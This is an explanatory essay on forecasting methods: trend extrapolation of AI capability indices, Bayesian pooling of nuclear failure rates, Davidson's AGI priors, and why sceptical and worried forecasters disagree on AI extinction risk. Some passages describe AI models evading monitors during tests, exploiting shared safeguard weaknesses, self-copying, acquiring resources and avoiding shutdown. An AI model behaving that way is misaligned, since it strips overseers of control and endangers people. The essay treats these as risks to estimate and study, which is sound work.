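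To test the approach, Ho and colleagues extended the trend forward from September 2024, and their forecast for the following year was slightly too low. They had deliberately chosen the worst moment, just before the first reasoning models appeared. Their error was much smaller than the 19 points for the single line in the table above. That line used only five models, starting with GPT-4 in 2023, while their trend had a longer history.

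An index value is hard to interpret, so they converted it into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The relationship between the two measures may not hold that far beyond the data. A high index also doesn't guarantee useful work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

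### Allowing for the next break

Based on the September 2026 scores, the forecast for the end of 2027 is 182 with a single line, 184 with the reasoning models alone and 192 with the latest four records. The first two are now close because most of the record-setting models are reasoning models. Pooling the old era with the new one therefore barely changes the forecast, and the larger risk is that another break in the trend will make both lines wrong.

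Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for a record-setting model at the start of 2027 is 166 to 176, but it assumes that the current trend continues. There has been one break in trend in about three and a half years, which suggests a 25% chance of another in any given year. Because this estimate is based on only one break, its 95% interval runs from about 1% to 80%.

The forecaster can weight the possibilities by their probabilities, as with the robust prior. If the rate doubled at the start of 2027, the index would reach about 198 by the end of the year, and if it halved, about 177. With a 25% chance of a break, equally likely to go either way, the average forecast is 185, one point above the reasoning line. But the range is much wider, and someone preparing for a fast year should plan for a one in eight chance of an index near 198.

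## Estimating the probability of rare and unprecedented AI harms

Forecasters have scores for a new benchmark within weeks of its release, but a rare accident may not happen at a given site for decades. Nuclear safety analysts have dealt with this shortage of case-specific evidence since at least the early 1980s by combining one plant's record with the rest of the industry's.

### One plant and its industry

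Kaplan (1983), in *On a Two-Stage Bayesian Procedure for Determining Failure Rates from Experiential Data*, applied Bayes' theorem twice. The first stage turns general failure data into a distribution of failure rates, and the second updates that distribution with the record of one machine or plant. Kelly and Atwood (2008), in *Bayesian Modeling of Population Variability*, describe the procedure as closely related to the modern hierarchical model. Analysts used it in risk assessments for several American power companies, while many analyses for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission have used empirical Bayes.

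The usual model for such data is the gamma-Poisson. Each plant has its own true rate of events per year, and the number of events in a given period follows a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that occur at a constant average rate. The plants' true rates come from a gamma distribution, a curve over the positive numbers. Two numbers determine this curve, a shape a and a rate b, and its average is a/b. After x events in t years, the estimate for one plant is:

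(a + x) / (b + t)

The industry's record therefore counts as b extra years of observation containing a events, and the weight on the plant's own record is t / (b + t).

Kelly and Atwood apply the model to failures of the outside power supply at nuclear plants. Their 23 records each cover between 4 and 26 years, and together they contain 29 failures in 332 years. Empirical Bayes gives a shape of 2.1 and a rate of 23 years, so the average is 0.09 failures a year, or about one every 11 years. The highest raw rate is 0.28 a year, from three failures in 10.9 years, and pooling lowers it to 0.15. A longer record with five failures in 21.5 years has a lower raw rate, 0.23, but a higher pooled one, 0.16. Eight records contain no failures. For the longest of these, at 26 years, the pooled estimate is 0.04 a year, which is far more believable than zero.

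### Ten years without an event

Suppose a plant has run for 10 years without a certain kind of accident, and such accidents happen at an average rate of 1% a year across the industry. A gamma distribution with shape 1 and rate 100 has this average, and so does one with shape 0.1 and rate 10. Under the first, the plants' true rates have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Under the second, it is about 3 points, because most plants are almost perfectly safe and a few are dangerous.

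| Class average | Shape, rate | Estimate after 10 years with no accident | Estimate after 10 years with one accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1, 100 | 0.91% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 0.1, 10 | 0.50% | 5.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.1, 100 | 0.091% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.01, 10 | 0.050% | 5.1% |

With no accidents, the estimate equals the class average multiplied by b / (b + t). The ten quiet years therefore reduce the average by 9% under the tighter prior and by half under the looser one. Lowering the class average tenfold while keeping b the same lowers both estimates exactly tenfold. (If the analyst keeps the shapes at 1 and 0.1 instead, the new estimates are 0.099% and 0.091%.)

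Years without an accident have so little influence because they are likely whichever average is right. A plant with a true rate of 1% a year has a 90% chance of a decade without an accident, and one with a rate of 0.1% has a 99% chance. It would take about 250 accident-free years to favour the lower rate by ten to one. A single accident is much stronger evidence. Under the looser priors, it raises the estimate to more than 5% a year, and the class average then has little effect on the estimate.

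The form of the distribution also matters when cases differ by orders of magnitude. In their second example, Kelly and Atwood model the failure rates of digital control equipment, which vary enormously between sources. When they replaced the gamma distribution with a lognormal, in which the logarithms of the rates follow a bell curve, the average failure rate became twelve times as high, while the median fell by about a third. The lognormal average was even higher than the 95th percentile, because a small chance of extremely high rates dominated it. Kelly and Atwood suggest using the median in such cases because it is more representative. But expected losses depend on the average, so someone deciding how much to spend on safety can't simply switch to the median.

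Nuclear analysts also still disagree about how to do the fitting, even though their field has standard equipment and decades of records. *Fitting of failure rate data to gamma-Poisson distribution*, from Idaho National Laboratory, reports that current algorithms give inconsistent answers and that the method can vary with the analyst's subjective judgement.

### Davidson's priors for AI timelines

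The same arithmetic can give a probability for something that has never happened. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) used it to estimate when researchers would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asked what someone should believe if they knew only how much effort had gone into AI since 1956 and that nobody had yet built AGI.

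In the simplest version, each year is a trial with the same unknown chance of success. If the chance for the first year is 1/N, then after n failures the chance for the next year is:

1 / (N + n/v)

Davidson calls v the number of virtual successes. It measures the forecaster's initial confidence about the difficulty, and it plays the same role as the gamma distribution's shape parameter. With N at 100 and ten failures, a v of 1 gives 1/110 (0.91%) and a v of 0.1 gives 1/200 (0.5%), the same results as for the nuclear plant.

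Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for events with no track record, is the case where N is 2 and v is 1. Applied in 2020, it gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But it also implies that the field's founders should have expected a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten. Davidson therefore chose N from reference classes.

| Reference class | First-year chance it suggests | Davidson's view of the class |
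|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000, with estimates of 1/300 and 1/50 | Most informative |
| Technology that transforms work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 | Weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

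He considered mathematical conjectures, the class with the best data, the least relevant. The most relevant class had 11 examples, with a median completion time of 75 years, but they were all successes, so he had to guess how much to allow for projects that failed. He combined the four classes by judgement and settled on about 1/300, with a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100. He also chose v by judgement, based on which updates looked reasonable. For example, he thought that 50 years of failure should not cut an initial estimate of 1/100 to 1/600, as a v of 0.1 would.

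With N at 300 and v at 1, the 64 years without AGI lower its annual chance only from 1/300 to 1/364, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4%. That 4% becomes anything from 1.5% to 9% as N varies across Davidson's range, while halving v lowers it only from 4% to 3.6%. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) likewise says that the choice of reference classes makes a big difference to the conclusions.

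Davidson also tried measuring trials by research effort and by computing power rather than by years. Both were growing fast, so the coming years would contain more trials, and his central estimates rose to 8% and 15%. He then gave the three versions starting weights of 30% each, left 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and updated these weights on the lack of success so far. This gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and other plausible inputs gave between 1% and 18%.

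These numbers are now out of date. The framework deliberately left out evidence of how close AI systems were to AGI, so counting 2021 to 2025 as five more failures only lowers the annual chance in the calendar version from 1/364 to 1/369. Davidson thought the framework's near-term figures were too high because the best systems of 2021 were far less capable than AGI. That argument is much weaker now that Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 update on AI timelines, the median expert gave even odds that by 2030 AI would complete 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028. Capability measurements like the time horizon are now a better place to start, but forecasters can still use Davidson's method for events that have no such measurements leading up to them.

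### Harms that leave a record

Some AI harms happen often enough for ordinary partial pooling. The expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* answered questions about financial losses from cybercrime and about a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. Past losses provide a base rate for the cybercrime question, but AI has never caused a catastrophe of that size.

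Service outages are a simple case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI companies average four serious outages a year and that their true rates have a standard deviation of two. The matching gamma distribution has a shape of 4 and a rate of 1. A company with nine outages in its first year gets an estimate of (4 + 9) / (1 + 1), or 6.5 a year, and its own record already has half the weight. If it has nine a year for two more years, the estimate rises to 7.75 and its own record has three quarters of the weight.

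Deciding what to count is harder. A year of operation represents roughly the same exposure at most nuclear plants, but an AI service may have ten times as many users this year as last. Reported incidents of fraud could then rise tenfold without any change in the risk to each user. The forecaster should replace t with a better measure of exposure, such as the number of users or transactions. Similarly, when Davidson considered counting from 5000 BC, he gave ancient years less weight than modern ones because technology advanced more slowly in ancient times.

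The number of reported incidents can also rise without any rise in harm, for example if journalists start paying more attention to chatbots. And the Poisson distribution requires events to be independent, which they may not be. One successful method of fraud can spread to thousands of criminals within weeks. In that case the counts will vary more than a Poisson distribution implies, and a forecaster who ignores this will put too much weight on one bad year.

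### Harms that have never happened

The record contains no instance of human extinction, or of loss of control on the scale that worries people. Loss of control means that people cannot stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. As with the plant that had ten years without an event, the estimate for these harms depends almost entirely on the class average. Advanced AI has existed for only a few years, so the record is also short.

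People who look back will never find a past human extinction, whether the true rate was 1% a year or a thousandth of that. On one view, the years without an extinction are therefore no evidence about the rate, and the estimate stays at the class average. On another, they are still weak evidence of a low rate, because a safer world is more likely to contain someone to look back. In the nuclear example, the choice is between 1% and 0.91% with the tighter prior, and between 1% and 0.5% with the looser one. Both differences are small compared with the effect of choosing a class whose average is ten times lower.

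Engineers rely less on the reference class by dividing an accident into steps. If a plant loses outside power 0.09 times a year, and its backup generators fail once in every 1,000 such emergencies (an invented figure), it will lose all power about once in 11,000 years. No plant has run that long, but the industry has records for each step. Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the generators are no more likely to fail during a power cut than at other times, and a flood that brings down the grid could also swamp the generators.

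AI evaluators can treat the early steps towards a loss of control in the same way. They can count how often models try to evade a monitor during tests and how often the monitor catches them, then pool these rates across models. However, a capable system could look for a weakness that several safeguards share, so safeguard failures may be much more closely linked than generator failures. There is no record of the final steps, in which an escaped system gains enough power to do irreversible harm, so the forecaster again has to choose a reference class for them.

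### What sceptical and worried forecasters compared AI with

Such choices help explain why, in the 2023 study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the sceptics' median estimate of existential risk ended at 0.12% and the worried group's at 20%. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would kill everyone, since humanity had survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the worried group thought it was the claim that people would keep surviving alongside something more intelligent than themselves.

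The gap between the groups was much smaller for outcomes other than extinction caused by an AI's own actions.

| Outcome by 2100 | Median sceptic | Median worried participant |
|---|---|---|
| AI intentionally causes human extinction | 0.02% | 12% |
| AI unintentionally causes human extinction | 0.01% | 3% |
| People use AI to cause human extinction | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| Misuse of AI causes a large drop in human wellbeing | 4% | 2% |

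The sceptics were more pessimistic about the last of these. Both groups could draw on a long history of technology being misused, which may be why their forecasts were so close. The two groups also gave similar chances, 30% and 40%, that AI would cause at least one of a wider set of disasters, including the death of half the population, within the next thousand years. Much of their disagreement is therefore about timing. The median sceptic expected AI to displace humans in 2450 as the main force shaping the future, and the median worried participant expected this in 2045.

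The sceptics' reference class is large because people have often predicted that a new technology would quickly transform or destroy society. These predictions usually failed, as with the Y2K computer bug. Technologies take decades to spread, and people respond to dangers as they grow. Extinction also requires a long series of things to go wrong, and one sceptic pointed out that humans have never tried to hunt down every last cockroach. Deceiving or attacking people would also have downsides for an AI, and other powerful AI systems may have an interest in stopping it. A reader of Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* argued that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong. The reader thought the AI risk argument's failure to persuade people chosen for their forecasting records was strong evidence that it is wrong too.

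The worried participants replied that none of those technologies could outthink the people who used it. They pointed to the large mammals that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived, even though humans mostly did not intend to exterminate them. They thought an AI could be dangerous in the same way, because having more resources and being protected from shutdown would help it achieve almost any goal. Training might not prevent this, since a system that behaves well in training may pursue something else in new situations. An AI would not need robots, because it could act through computers or pay people to act for it. They also thought that developers would eventually build a system with an unlimited goal, and that safer systems might be too restricted to stop it.

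Both classes provide less evidence than their size suggests. The extinct mammals belonged to many species, but they all encountered the same new species, humans, so they are closer to one case than to a hundred. The failed predictions about technology are more independent of one another, but none of them tested what happens when people build something more capable than themselves. Humanity's long survival is mainly evidence about natural dangers, and any observer must belong to a species that has survived so far.

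The groups also divided the problem into steps in opposite ways. To take an invented example, a sceptic might say that four things must all go wrong and give each a 20% chance, which makes the risk 0.16%. A worried forecaster might say that three things must all go right and give each a 90% chance, which makes the risk 27%. None of these step probabilities looks extreme, yet the results are close to the groups' initial medians of 0.10% and 25%. Multiplying the step probabilities assumes that the steps are independent. The sceptic's figure is too low if one failure makes the others more likely, and the worried forecaster's is too high if one success makes the others more likely.

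### What a hierarchical model could add

Forecasters using a model that included both classes would have to state how much weight they give each one. Suppose the risk is 25% if the arrival of a more intelligent species is the right comparison and zero otherwise. The median sceptic's 0.12% then implies a chance of about 1 in 200 that the comparison is right, while the worried group's 20% implies 80%. The 0.12% figure alone doesn't show whether a sceptic accepts the 1 in 200 or thinks the comparison is plausible but the risk under it is far below 25%.

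The model would also show how much a low risk estimate depends on confidence in rejecting the more worrying comparison. Someone who gives that comparison a 10% chance cannot estimate the total risk at below 2.5%, however safe AI looks under every other comparison. This weight works like the chance of departure in a robust prior, and the forecaster has to supply it. Humanity's survival so far can't determine the weight, because survival was expected under both comparisons.

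Events in the next few years could shift it a little. Rosenberg and colleagues asked whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic put this at 1% and the median worried participant at 25%. We can treat these as the predictions of the two comparisons. Someone who starts with equal weights should then raise the weight on the more worrying comparison to 96% if evaluators reach that conclusion, and lower it only to 43% if they don't.

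The participants' own answers suggest a similar imbalance. The median sceptic would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% after such a finding, but considered the finding very unlikely. The median worried participant would lower theirs from 25% to about 23% without one. This question was among the best that the groups found in eight weeks, but its answer would on average close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents. Some questions would widen the gap. The worried group would become much less worried if several prominent safety researchers halved their estimates of the risk, while most sceptics would ignore this.

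Better data on the reference classes can also change people's estimates. Six of the 11 worried participants lowered theirs during the study, one of them after learning more about how often other species had died out after humans arrived. Three others cited the growing response from governments and the public, which is evidence about the present case rather than any reference class.

There is no suitable forecasting record for choosing between the groups' methods. Most research on judgemental forecasting covers questions that resolve within two years. On the early questions from the 2022 tournament, neither superforecasters nor specialists were clearly more accurate, and even if one group had been, it might have no advantage on a question about 2100.

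For some decisions, the two sides don't need to agree on how much weight to give each comparison. One sceptic wrote that "a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1% chance of losing most of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance. Suppose a safety measure is justified whenever the risk is at least 1%. If the risk under the more worrying comparison is 25%, anyone who thinks there is at least a 4% chance that this comparison is the right one should support the measure. That threshold rises to 20% if the risk under the comparison is only 5%.
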